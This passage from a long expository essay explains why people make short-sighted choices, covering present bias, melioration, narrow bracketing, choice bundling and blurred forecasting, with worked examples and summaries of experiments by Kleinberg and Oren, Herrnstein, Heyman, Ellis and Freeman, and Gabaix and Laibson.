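In one example, β is 0.5 and there are three routes. The balanced route and the tempting route share the same first step.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | How it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard start | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Balanced | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Tempting | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

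The person sets out on the balanced route. After the first step, finishing it seems to total 8 + 4 = 12, while the tempting route seems to total 2 + 8 = 10. The person switches to the tempting route, which they had not planned to take, and ends up with a total of 26, the highest of the three.

The loss can be much larger than this. Suppose that waiting is free and the task that costs 10 gets 20% harder each day. Doing it tomorrow costs 12, which looks like 9.6, so the person waits as before. The next day the person compares 12 with 14.4, which looks like 11.5, and waits again. After 30 days the task costs about 2,374. Kleinberg and Oren showed that the person keeps waiting whenever the cost of finishing grows at each step by a factor smaller than 1/β, which is 1.25 here. Each extra stage multiplies the final cost, so the loss can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

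The points in this example form a row, one for each day, and an arrow runs from every point straight to the goal, so the drawing looks like a fan. Kleinberg and Oren proved that every graph in which the loss is exponentially large must contain a fan whose size is at least a fixed fraction of the number of points in the graph. To see the fan, one may have to merge neighbouring points, ignore others and disregard the direction of the arrows.

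A present-biased person moves to the next stage only if the lowest cost of finishing from there is at most 1/β times the lowest cost of finishing from the current stage. With β = 0.8, the remaining cost can rise by at most 25% a step. Reaching an enormous cost therefore takes many steps, and at many of those stages the person still had a separate, less costly way to finish. Quitting smoking can look like this, since a smoker could stop on any day and may find it harder the longer he or she goes on. This pattern of separate ways to finish, called a fan, is not enough to produce an enormous cost. The cost of finishing also has to keep rising, and the person has to keep believing that the next step will be the last.

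A small change in β usually leaves a person's route unchanged, but occasionally it changes the route greatly. In any graph, varying β from 0 to 1 produces no more distinct routes than there are arrows. In the example in which each day's delay costs 2, a person with β = 0.84 does the task at once, while a person with β = 0.83 puts it off indefinitely.

Kleinberg and Oren model people who give up by placing a reward at the goal, which β also discounts. In their example, a student must complete two projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. The reward for finishing is 16, but with β = 0.5 the student always values it at 8.

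The student does nothing in the first week. In the second week, doing one project now and one later seems to take 4 + 2 = 6 in effort, while leaving both to the end seems to take 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the third week, the two projects take 9 in effort and the reward seems worth only 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher makes the first project due by the end of the second week, she does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes. Losing the option of leaving both to the end makes her better off, even by her own original plan, whereas a person without present bias could never gain from losing an option.

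*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) describes how researchers have extended these graphs to sophisticated people and to people whose bias varies at random. Others have studied how a second party, called the principal, could steer the person. In *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), the principal can remove options to make sure that the person completes certain steps. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), Belova, Dementiev and colleagues let the principal add options too.

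In their example, Alice manages an engineer, Bob, who has β = 0.5. She wants him to carry out a thorough evaluation and has promised him a reward of 36, which looks like 18 to him. Every route that includes the evaluation looks like 20 units of effort, so he won't take one. If she removes his favourite shortcut, he moves to another route that also skips the evaluation and looks like 18. Alice therefore also adds an easy link from partway along that route to the evaluation. Bob sets out planning to skip the evaluation, but when he reaches the link, taking it looks like 11 and carrying on looks like 12. He does the evaluation, although he would have refused the same path at the start, when it looked like 20.5. The plan works because Bob changes his mind partway, and his bias remains.

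Belova and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of such additions and removals is NP-hard even for graphs almost as simple as trees, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But they found an efficient method for tree-like graphs in which the possible amounts of remaining effort take few different values. An employer or government trying to redesign a long series of choices for people with different values of β has a much harder problem than a teacher setting one deadline, who doesn't need these methods.

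### How strong present bias is

To estimate β, researchers can ask people to divide work or money between two dates, then ask again when the earlier date arrives. Someone without present bias should give the same answer both times. If people who planned to do half the work on the earlier date now want to leave more of it for the later one, the size of the shift gives an estimate of β.

Most early experiments used money, which is a poor measure of how much weight people give to the present. A person who chooses $100 today over $110 next month may spend none of it today, and someone with savings or a credit card can spend before a payment arrives. Part of the pattern in these choices may also come from the difficulty of the calculation rather than a preference for the present.

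Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, followed people over time as they chose when to do real work, and ran a companion study with money. They found very little inconsistency in the choices about money and considerably more in the choices about effort. People with more present bias in their choices about effort were also more likely to want a binding commitment, which is some evidence that the measure captures a problem people recognise in themselves.

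Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, but estimates varied widely across studies. Researchers had also been somewhat more likely to report results that showed the bias. In the money studies, the estimate depended on how soon the "current" payment arrived.

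Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) covered 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for consumption.

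These estimates lead to different predictions for the 10-unit task. At β = 0.938, doing it tomorrow looks like 11.3 units, so the person does it today and would wait only if the daily loss were below about 0.66. At β = 0.75, the person would wait at any daily loss below about 3.33, and so could lose up to 100 units over thirty days. Anyone who uses the money estimate to predict how people diet or exercise will probably underestimate procrastination.

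The estimates may also understate present bias in the most tempting cases. In *Temptation*, an experiment on work in two different weeks, Reddinger (2025) compared decisions that people made two days ahead with decisions they made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the decision was certain as well as immediate. Experiments that carry out only some of a person's choices make the consequence of each choice uncertain, so they may understate present bias.

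Gülüm Taş and colleagues reviewed 78 empirical studies of present bias. In studies they cite of behavior outside the laboratory, present-biased people borrowed more on credit cards, overspent more and used more electricity, which they paid for at the end of the month. In India, present-biased people were less likely to buy efficient air conditioners and refrigerators because they focused on the price and undervalued the later savings.

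The evidence on habits fits fairly well with the idea that present-biased people make plans and then break them. A French study found that present-biased people were no more likely than others to start smoking, but they quit later in life and after more failed attempts. In studies of exercise, present bias mattered for whether people kept exercising but not for whether they started.

Other studies in the review are weaker evidence for present bias, because they measured impatience in general. In the United States, more impatient people had a higher body mass index, and in Korea, people who discounted the future heavily were less willing to have lung cancer screening. A person with a high but constant discount rate would behave the same way without ever breaking a plan. Most of the links are also correlations. Poverty, for example, might make people both borrow more and choose earlier rewards.

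β does not seem to be fixed for life either. The review cites a Japanese study that found the 2011 tsunami increased present bias but left ordinary discounting unchanged, and another that found people became less present-biased during the COVID-19 pandemic. A person's β at 25 may therefore be a poor predictor of their choices at 60.

### Other explanations of the same behaviour

Present bias may explain too little about addiction, where people most often say they acted against their own wishes. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, point out that many addicts abstain for a short time, often through painful withdrawal, and then relapse long afterwards. A present-biased person who is aware of the bias should find the immediate pain the hardest part. A constant β also doesn't explain why returning to an old neighbourhood sets off a craving, or why some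 addicts call their choice a mistake even while they are making it.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest that cues such as places can put a drug user's brain into a "hot" mode, in which the person pictures the pleasure of the drug and few of the other consequences. The person's preferences stay the same, and the mistake comes from what they have in mind. Higher prices or general education in self-control might then do little for someone in that state, while avoiding the cues might help a lot.

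Some behaviour that looks like present bias may come from patience that varies. One well-known theory of credit holds that lenders offer easy terms for early repayment because naive borrowers expect to repay early, then repay late and pay a penalty. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, found that similar contracts can arise even when borrowers have consistent preferences. In their model, a borrower's patience changes at random from one period to the next. The borrower knows this, plans for each case in advance, and sticks to the plan. In an impatient period, the borrower takes money early on worse terms.

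If borrowers are naive, rules against harsh penalties could protect them from the consequences of misjudging how impatient they will be. But Chatterjee and Garrett show that if borrowers judge the chance of an impatient period correctly, a regulator facing the same limits as the lenders cannot make them better off. A late payment alone does not show whether it was part of the borrower's plan.

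## The view that people judge each choice by itself

Present-biased people plan for the long-run result they want and then break the plan. Other people reach a bad result without being impatient or breaking any plan. Each time, they take the better of the options in front of them without considering how each choice affects the others. In melioration, a person ignores how today's choice changes the value of later options. In narrow bracketing, a person weighs choices one at a time although only their combined result matters.

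### Caviar and hamburger

*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) explains melioration with the example of a person who lives on caviar and hamburger, both free. Hamburger tastes the same however often the person eats it, but caviar loses its appeal the more they have eaten lately. A meliorator picks whichever would taste better tonight, and so keeps choosing caviar until it tastes no better than hamburger. Someone who takes the long view eats caviar less often, so that they still enjoy it as a treat.

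Suppose a hamburger dinner is always worth 4, and a caviar dinner is worth 10 minus 1 for every tenth of recent dinners that were caviar. The meliorator settles at caviar for 60% of dinners, where caviar is also worth 4. The average dinner is then worth 4, the same as if every dinner were hamburger. If only 30% of dinners were caviar, each caviar dinner would be worth 7 and the average dinner would be worth 4.9.

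Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. Herrnstein and his colleagues call the damage that tonight's caviar does to later dinners an internality, an effect of a person's choice on his or her own later self that the person ignores or underweights. They write the problem for two periods. Satisfaction in the first, U₁, depends on the caviar C₁ and hamburger H₁ that the person eats then. Satisfaction in the second, U₂, depends on the food eaten then and also on C₁. If the foods cost P_C and P_H and the budget is fixed, the person divides first-period spending so that

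(∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ × ∂U₂/∂C₁) / P_C = (∂U₁/∂H₁) / P_H

The term ∂U₁/∂C₁ is the extra satisfaction now from a little more caviar, and ∂U₂/∂C₁ is the effect of that caviar on later satisfaction, which is negative here. The right-hand side is the extra satisfaction from a little more hamburger. Dividing by the prices gives satisfaction per dollar, so the two foods can be compared. The weight μ (mu) is how much the person takes the internality into account. It is 0 for a meliorator and 1 for someone who maximises satisfaction over both periods.

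In the dinner example, the share of caviar dinners is 0.6/(1 + μ). A person who gives the internality half its proper weight (μ = 0.5) eats caviar at 40% of dinners and averages 4.8, which recovers most of the loss.

Overwork follows the same pattern, but is worse because the habit also damages the alternative. Evenings at the office harm family life, which makes evenings at home less pleasant. The more harm the habit does, the better another evening at the office looks by comparison.

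Richard Herrnstein, a Harvard psychologist, came to this idea through experiments on animals. Rats and pigeons choosing between two sources of food often miss a quarter to a third of the rewards they could have had. In *Rational Choice Theory*, Herrnstein (1990) attributed this to what he called the matching law, under which behaviour settles where every option still in use gives the same average return. He thought economists' theory of rational choice was the right guide for people who want to get the most, but that it described their actual behaviour poorly. He acknowledged that most of his evidence came from animals.

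### The faster key

In 1986 Herrnstein and his colleagues tested this idea with 17 people. Each person sat at two keys and earned two cents for every press, and then had to wait before pressing again. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the person had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. Participants had 100 practice choices and then ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The researchers did not tell them what controlled the waits.

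The best strategy was to press key 2 every time until the last few presses, but nobody followed it. All but one person chose key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% of them chose it at least nine times out of ten. Always choosing key 1 earned 67% of the maximum.

In one of the 1993 experiments, the wait for each coin depends on r, the share of the last ten choices that went to the faster key. The wait is 2 + 4r seconds after that key and 4 + 4r seconds after the other. A person who always takes the faster key therefore waits 6 seconds for each coin, while one who never takes it waits 4, so the first person earns a third fewer coins in the same time. Each press of the faster key saves 2 seconds now but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, a net loss of 2 seconds. The person who always takes the faster key doesn't see this loss, because each choice is between waiting 6 seconds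 and waiting 8.

### How far people can see the effect of their own choices

The 1993 paper by Herrnstein and colleagues reports five experiments on when people notice an internality. In the first, 64 people used an on-screen "money machine" that dropped a coin from whichever of two hoppers they chose. After 150 practice runs, they had 400 runs for money. One hopper stood for work and the other for time at home. Choosing work lowered the value of later coins from both hoppers, but more steeply for work. People would earn the most by choosing home about 86% of the time, whereas a pure meliorator would choose it about 20% of the time.

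The researchers varied the averaging window, which is the number of recent choices that affected the coins. The window was the last 6 choices for half the participants and the last 20 for the rest. A longer window spreads the harm from a choice over more of the later coins, which makes the harm harder to notice but does not reduce the total.

Each person received a score that was 1 at the best possible mix of choices and 0 at the meliorator's mix. The average was 0.81 with the short window and 0.67 with the long one, so most people in this experiment were closer to maximising than to meliorating. They also improved as the session went on. An on-screen arrow showing the recent mix of choices made no significant difference. With the long window, choices were more scattered and quite a few people split theirs about equally, which may mean they were guessing.

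The second experiment matched the caviar case more closely. Sixteen people chose between an option that lost value quickly the more they chose it and one whose value moved gently the other way. The best mix had about 33% of the first option, and the meliorator's mix had about 75%. In the first session the index was 0.53 with the short window and 0.27 with the long one. Everyone then switched windows for a second session, and the index was about 0.5 for both. People who used the long window second did much better with it than those who used it first, so some of what they had learned seems to have carried over. Each group had only eight people, so these averages are rough.

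In the third experiment, 44 people faced one of two versions of the two-key problem. In one version, the tempting key lowered the value of later coins, and in the other it lengthened later waits. People chose the tempting key about 30% of the time in the coin version and almost 80% of the time in the wait version. Coin values appeared on the screen as numbers, while people had to judge the waits for themselves. Most habits are more like the waits, since people have to judge for themselves how a late night, for example, will affect next week's mood.

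Waiting is also unpleasant, so people might have seen the effect but been too impatient to act on it. The fourth experiment tested this on 64 people by having each coin add a cent in one session and take away a cent in the other. When coins cost money, people wanted them to fall slowly. The key with the shorter wait was then the better choice because it slowed all the later coins, so impatience would have helped. People did do slightly better when they were losing coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They did badly in both sessions when the last ten choices counted. Even when only the last three counted, about 15 seconds of history, they got only a little more than halfway to the best result.

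The last experiment tested whether telling people how their choices affected the payoffs was enough to improve those choices. It had three groups of 12, all playing the version with waits. One group got no hint. Another read that repeatedly choosing one option might speed up or slow down the payoffs. A third read exactly which option sped up both payoffs and which slowed both down. By the end, the groups were choosing the tempting option 86%, 73% and 40% of the time. Of the 12 people with the full explanation, only three came close to the best strategy, and two still meliorated.

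The people given the vaguer hint got worse with practice, making the tempting choice 58% of the time in the first two-thirds of the session and 73% in the last third. When the researchers asked people why they had ignored the instructions, some said they had not believed the instructions or had come to doubt them because of what they saw on the screen. Every press confirmed which option was faster. Several people who had chosen badly could still state a sensible rule afterwards.

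A meliorator needs to know only the current payoff of each option. To maximise, a person must also know how each choice changes later payoffs, and use both to work out the best mix of choices. So it is not surprising that people fall back on melioration when the effect on later payoffs is hard to see. The four researchers disagreed about whether the results of the last experiment showed a failure of understanding or of will.

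Herrnstein and his colleagues also called melioration "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice. People fast before a good dinner, for example, and avoid drugs because they fear addiction. The stakes in these sessions were about $10, and the longest window was 20 choices. Drinking or overwork may take years to cause harm. The trend in the experiments suggests that people would handle such effects worse, but no session lasted that long. Outside the laboratory, people also have help from customs such as three meals a day, one cocktail before supper and the nine-to-five working day. Herrnstein and his colleagues suggest that these customs persist partly because they stop people from choosing one moment at a time.

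### Heyman's account of addiction

The psychologist Gene Heyman, a former collaborator of Herrnstein's, applied the idea to drugs. Heyman (2013) argues in *Addiction* that excessive drug use needs no special mechanism, just as a hurricane needs no physics beyond that of ordinary weather. He starts from three principles: the value of an activity changes with how often a person has chosen it, people always take the option that looks better, and which option looks better depends on whether they consider one choice or a whole series.

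His example is a dinner guest whose host keeps offering brandy. Each time, one more brandy is better than none, so the guest accepts until he is too drunk to answer. But each drink makes the next less enjoyable and spoils other things, and his family will disown him if he comes home drunk again. Judged over the whole evening and what follows, the best number of brandies is zero. A guest who considers only the next drink would agree with one who considers the whole evening about what each drink is worth at each moment.

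Heyman also works through a case in which some drug use is worthwhile. A person who decides one occasion at a time chooses the drug about 80% of the time, while one who compares whole combinations of choices chooses it about 18% of the time. Much of the gap arises because drug use damages jobs, family and friendships, which makes them less attractive alternatives to the drug. If the alternative is something highly valued that improves with practice and that the drug does not spoil, both ways of deciding lead to nearly the same low level of use. The theory therefore predicts that addiction depends heavily on the alternatives a person has. Heyman's users leave the later harms out of the decision to take the next dose, whereas users in the economists' theory of rational addiction foresee those harms and accept them.

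As evidence, Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, points out that most people who meet the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for addiction stop using illegal drugs by about the age of 30, usually without professional help. Factors associated with quitting include legal trouble, money and the wish for family members' respect. He also reports that a person's chance of quitting in any given year is about the same however long ago the addiction began. Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain, but concludes that the changes do not remove the ability to stop.

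The figures on quitting depend on who counts as addicted. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* uses a US survey in which 24.9% of people had met the standard criteria for an alcohol disorder at some point and 9.9% had met them in the past year. On that basis, 60% had recovered. Stricter criteria, meant to pick out people with a real disorder, gave 6.8% and 4.3%, and the recovery rate fell to 37%. The calculation also counts anyone who went one year without meeting the criteria as recovered. These figures concern alcohol, while Heyman's claim about quitting by 30 concerns illegal drugs, but they show how much a broad definition can raise the recovery rate. The article also argues that a person who eventually quits may still have lacked control while addicted.

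Another difficulty is that many addicts say they do not want the drug. George Ainslie, whose work on discounting led to the models of present bias, regards this as the central puzzle of addiction. A guest who thinks only of the next brandy has no reason to be dismayed at accepting it. Heyman's theory can allow for regret if people switch between the two ways of looking at a choice, but he would then need to explain when they switch. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that places and other cues change what a drug user has in mind, which could explain the switching. Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015), in *Alternative Models of Addiction*, see Heyman's work as part of an attempt to get past an old dispute over whether addiction is a moral failing or a brain disease.

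### Two reasonable choices that make a bad pair

In melioration, one choice changes the payoffs of later ones. People can also go wrong when nothing changes over time and they make all the choices at once. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine facing two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

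Seventy-three percent of people took the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second. Each choice is easy to defend, since many people like a certain gain and would take a risk to avoid a certain loss. Together, the two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the two combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

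Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, note that when Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the test with real money, only 28% chose the worse pair. The other 72% did not necessarily combine the decisions, because people might choose most of the remaining pairs whether they judged the decisions separately or together. The test can therefore identify some people who bracket narrowly, but it cannot show how many there are.

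### How many people bracket narrowly

Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that could tell the two apart. In one of them, 101 people bought imaginary apples and oranges with tokens, in two shops, and received money for the final basket. The payment in dollars was 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)², which rewards variety. A printed table showed what every basket was worth. One of the decisions looked like this:

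| How the person chooses | Shop 1: 8 tokens (apples cost 2, oranges 1) | Shop 2: 24 tokens (both cost 2) | Final basket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best basket in each shop by itself | 1 apple, 6 oranges | 6 apples, 6 oranges | 7 apples, 12 oranges | $14.93 |
| Best basket from both shops together | 0 apples, 8 oranges | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 10 apples, 10 oranges | $16.00 |

Oranges are relatively cheap in the first shop, so a person who thinks about both shops buys only oranges there and gets the apples in the second. Differences in taste cannot justify the basket of a shopper who brackets narrowly, treating each shop separately, because the same tokens could have bought 7 apples and 13 oranges. On this decision, people who bracketed narrowly earned an average of $1.41 less than the highest possible payment, and those who bracketed broadly earned $0.29 less.

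In the other two experiments, Ellis and Freeman did not know what people wanted, so they tested whether people's choices were consistent with one another. One experiment had 99 people divide money between two investments, each of which paid out on half the rolls of a die, and the other had 102 people divide money between two strangers. A narrow bracketer who faces the same budget twice should make the same choice both times, whether or not it comes with a second decision. A broad bracketer should never end up with a total that dividing the two budgets differently could have improved without giving anything up.

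In one investment decision, the best pair of choices guaranteed $14 whatever the die showed. The most common pair paid $12 on half the rolls and $15.20 on the other half, which is riskier and averages $13.60. In the version with strangers, the few people who considered both parts together gave one stranger $12 and the other nothing in one part, then $2 and $14 in the other, so that each received $14. Anyone who saw only one part would have thought these people cared little about fairness.

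Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman rejected broad bracketing for 85–100% of participants, even after allowing for small mistakes. The choices of 40–43% fitted narrow but not broad bracketing. Many people matched neither pattern closely, so Ellis and Freeman also identified the pattern closest to each person's choices, penalizing patterns loose enough to fit almost anyone. On that measure, 74% bracketed narrowly (the same figure as in the published version, Ellis and Freeman 2024), 13% broadly and 6% in between. Broad bracketing was rarest with investments, at 2%, and most common with shopping, at 27%.

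Since so few people fell in between, narrow bracketing looks like a shortcut that people either use or don't. People rarely combined the two parts of the problem even when prompted to look at both. In a follow-up with 200 people online, some were told to examine both accounts before investing, and some saw the two accounts side by side. Only two of the 200 bracketed broadly. Among those who had to click between the accounts, 28 looked at both before every decision, and 21 of the 28 still bracketed narrowly.

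The two choices in these experiments appeared on adjacent sheets of paper or on the same screen. A saver's choices are months or years apart, which presumably makes them harder to combine, though the experiments do not test that. Some evidence comes from repeated choices. In 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found that people put less money into a risky investment when they decided and saw the results one round at a time than when they decided for three rounds at once. Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a single bet but offered to take a hundred of them.

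Narrow bracketing does harm only when choices interact. Ellis and Freeman point out that someone who values every extra dollar equally will make the same choices whether they judge them separately or together. A person who knows what $5 is worth to them loses nothing by judging each $5 coffee separately. Narrow bracketing can explain the $73,000 that daily coffee and snacks cost over 40 years only if people also make another mistake, such as treating small sums as nothing.

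### Telling melioration, narrow bracketing and present bias apart

All three can leave a person with a small pension or a drinking problem, but they involve different mistakes.

| Explanation | What the person gets wrong | Does it matter how soon the choice takes effect? | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Knows the consequences but gives extra weight to what happens now | Yes: the same person chooses well for next month | Fixing the choice in advance |
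| Melioration | Ignores how a choice changes the payoffs of later ones | No | Making the later effect visible and believable |
| Narrow bracketing | Does not combine choices whose results depend on each other | No: it can happen with two choices made together | Presenting the choices as one |

Suppose a restaurant asks the caviar lover to order a month of dinners in advance. A present-biased person who understands that caviar gets dull with repetition orders it for about 30% of the dinners, but on hamburger nights tries to switch to caviar. A meliorator goes by current tastes, orders caviar every night, and later in the month, when it has become dull, wants to swap some of it for hamburger. A narrow bracketer may know that caviar gets dull, but considers each dinner separately and so also orders caviar every night. If the menu listed whole months with their average enjoyment, the narrow bracketer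 would pick the best one.

The explanations can also overlap. Herrnstein and his colleagues list heavy discounting of the future as a possible cause of melioration, since the harm from a choice usually comes later. Heyman's dinner guest meliorates because he judges each drink by itself.

### When a narrow view helps

Read and colleagues argue that broad bracketing generally leaves people better off, but that narrower brackets sometimes produce better decisions. Someone who aims to run 21 miles a week can skip Monday and still be on course, and can tell themselves the same on Tuesday. If the goal is three miles a day, they miss it as soon as they skip Monday. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, the student would have left both projects to the last week, but passed the course once one of them had an earlier deadline.

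A daily goal helps by removing the chance to put things off. Budgets for separate kinds of spending may work the same way. Ellis and Freeman mention work by the economist Simone Galperti in which such budgets are the best choice for a person who wants to limit present bias but still needs to adapt to changing circumstances.

A daily target keeps a person from moving effort to the days when it does the most good. Suppose a self-employed driver stops each day on reaching $200. On a busy day at $40 an hour that takes 5 hours, and on a slow day at $20 an hour it takes 10, so the driver earns $400 for 15 hours. Working 7.5 hours on each day would have earned $450. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing* lists working hours and retirement saving among the areas where researchers have found signs of narrow bracketing. A daily target makes sense for a driver who would otherwise go home early every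 day, but a driver who would work the hours anyway is better off without one.

### Treating today's choice as a precedent

Ainslie proposed a remedy, which is to decide a series of choices together instead of judging each by itself. A hyperbolic discounter with k at 0.25 per day takes 100 today over 150 in four days, because the later reward is worth only 75 today. If the person makes a single decision for nine such choices, ten days apart and starting today, the rewards of 100 are worth 189.9 in total and the rewards of 150 are worth 191.7, so the person waits.

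Only the first pair favours the smaller reward, by 25. In each of the other eight pairs, both rewards are delayed and the larger one looks better, by about 4.8 in the second and third pairs and by less in each later pair. Added together, these advantages outweigh the pull of the immediate reward with nine choices but not quite with eight. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, call this the additive model, because the value of the bundle is the sum of the discounted values of its rewards. Bundling would make no difference to someone with a constant discount rate, since that person ranks every pair the same way.

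Ainslie's idea is that people in daily life can decide for many occasions at once, though nobody makes them, by treating today's choice as a precedent. One éclair has no noticeable effect on a dieter's weight, but it gives the dieter a reason to expect more éclairs, and so puts at risk everything the diet was supposed to achieve. A dieter who sees this is choosing each time between a whole series of éclairs and a whole series of refusals, and may adopt a personal rule, much like what philosophers call a resolution. Ainslie compares this to a bargain among a person's successive selves, in which tomorrow's self has a reason to keep to the diet only if today's self has done so.

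*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes two experiments in which people chose, every two weeks or so, between a smaller, sooner sum of money and a larger, later one. The first group was free to choose afresh each time. The second group was equally free, but the researchers suggested that their first choice would usually predict the later ones. For the third group, the first choice settled all the rest. The second group was more patient than the first, and the third was more patient still. Three of the review's four experiments on bundling, or linking choices together, found an effect.

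The results from the group with the binding choice show that the arithmetic of bundling works, but these participants needed no willpower because the researchers had taken away their later choices. The suggestion is the better test of Ainslie's idea, and its effect was smaller. Neither result shows whether a rule people make for themselves will hold for years against a real temptation.

In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied 302 cigarette smokers and found that bundling choices made both future gains and future losses of money matter more to them, especially losses. If the same is true for health, the total harm from continuing to smoke might move a smoker more than the total benefit from stopping.

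Choosing a whole series at once can also introduce errors. Read and Loewenstein found that people who choose several items together for use at different times pick more variety than people who choose each item when its time comes. This is partly because people choosing in advance treat the gaps between the occasions as shorter than they are. Someone who plans a month of dinners at once may therefore choose dishes that they will not want on the night.

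Personal rules also cause problems, according to Ainslie. Because so much depends on each choice, a single lapse can undo the whole rule. People may protect the rule by declaring an exception for the situation in which they failed, such as smoking after meals, and then stop trying there. They may avoid noticing their lapses, or care so much about keeping the rule that they get little pleasure from anything it covers. A rule that allowed occasional lapses would break less easily, but someone who expects to lapse has less to lose by giving in today.

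## The view that a short horizon is no mistake

All the explanations so far involve an error in arithmetic, self-control or how people group their choices. Some economists and psychologists doubt that people are making an error. One argument is that looking far ahead takes effort and yields unreliable forecasts, so it makes sense to look only a short way ahead. Another is that people foresee the results of their habits well enough and accept them.

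### Patient people with blurred forecasts

David Laibson, who applied the β and δ model to individual choices in the 1990s, later helped show that a person without present bias could behave much as if they had it. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes someone who cares about the future exactly as much as the present but cannot see it clearly.

Suppose an event t years away will bring satisfaction u. A person imagines the event and estimates its value as s, which equals u plus an error. The error has mean zero and variance σ_ε² × t, which grows with the delay. The person also knows what events of this kind are usually like: their true values have mean μ and variance σ_u². Gabaix and Laibson give the example of trips to Philadelphia, which are better in June than in January.

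The best way to combine two uncertain sources of information is to average them, weighting each by one divided by its variance. The weight on the imagined value is then

D(t) = [1/(σ_ε² × t)] / [1/(σ_ε² × t) + 1/σ_u²] = 1/(1 + a × t), where a = σ_ε²/σ_u²

and the best estimate is μ + D(t) × (s − μ). The number a compares the noise in a one-year forecast with how much such events really differ. If events of this kind are worth nothing on average, the estimate is D(t) × s. Across many people the errors in s cancel, so the average estimate is u/(1 + a × t). This is the hyperbolic formula from the earlier discussion of discounting, with a in place of k, yet nobody here discounts anything.

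If a is 0.1 per year, a benefit truly worth 100 looks on average as if it were worth 50 when it is 10 years away, 25 at 30 years and 20 at 40 years. If securing the benefit costs 30 today, a person with the average estimate pays when it is 10 years away but refuses when it is 30 years away, though the gain is 70 in both cases.

Plans reverse as well. With a at 0.25 a day, a person facing the earlier choice between 100 in ten days and 150 in fourteen plans to wait for the 150 but takes the 100 on the tenth day, just as the hyperbolic discounter did. The person's preferences are the same on both days, but by the tenth day the forecast of the 100 has become exact.

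The average event need not be worth zero. If it is worth 1 and a is 0.1, an event that will be worth −1 looks neutral from ten years away and mildly pleasant, at 0.5, from thirty. Distant harms therefore fade as much as distant benefits, which matters for habits such as smoking.

Gabaix and Laibson also describe a driver who spots a pothole far ahead. Swerving would mean a loss of 2 and hitting this pothole a loss of 4, but most potholes cause a loss of about 1. If the errors drivers make in judging size from a distance have nine times the variance found among potholes, drivers on average expect a loss of 1.3. They drive on and lose 4, although driving on was the right decision given what they knew.

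Ignoring small, distant effects works well across many different choices taken together. But someone who skips pension payments or smokes makes the same choice repeatedly, and ought to learn how much it matters. Defenders of the short horizon have to add that such lessons come too late. A saver finds out at 67 what the missed payments were worth, after the working years in which the knowledge would have been useful.

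### Telling blurred forecasts from impatience

An economist who fitted an ordinary discounting model to these people's choices would get the discount function 1/(1 + a × t) and conclude that they were impatient. Gabaix and Laibson prove this. Because data on choices alone cannot distinguish impatience from poor forecasting, they look at conditions that should make forecasts more or less accurate without changing how much a person cares about the future.

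Much of the evidence they collect fits this view. People who score higher on intelligence tests discount less, and people who are distracted or have been drinking discount more. How steeply someone discounts in one area of life says little about how steeply they discount in another, which would be odd if impatience were a fixed trait. Monkeys that chose between abstract rewards on a screen seemed to discount at 10% a second, but they discounted very little when the same delays came in a foraging task. In one experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing up a chore over time chose more patiently than people who decided at once. When researchers explained to older Americans how much Social Security payments grow if they retire later, the share working a year later was four percentage points higher.

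Some of this evidence fits other explanations equally well. Alcohol may weaken self-control as well as foresight, and intelligent people tend to have more money, which makes waiting easier. The hour of thinking and the Social Security lesson are better evidence because they added time or information and little else. They also show how limited the defence is. Gabaix and Laibson think the person's reasoning is sound, but that with better forecasts the person would choose more patiently and be better off. They add that present bias and ordinary discounting probably operate alongside blurred foresight.

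The defence works less well for exponential discounting, the standard form in economics. Noisy forecasts would produce exponential discounting only if the noise grew exponentially with the delay, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

### How far ahead people plan

If thinking ahead takes effort, people should do more of it when the benefit is worth that effort. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews resource rationality, an approach that works out the best behaviour for someone whose mental operations take time and effort.

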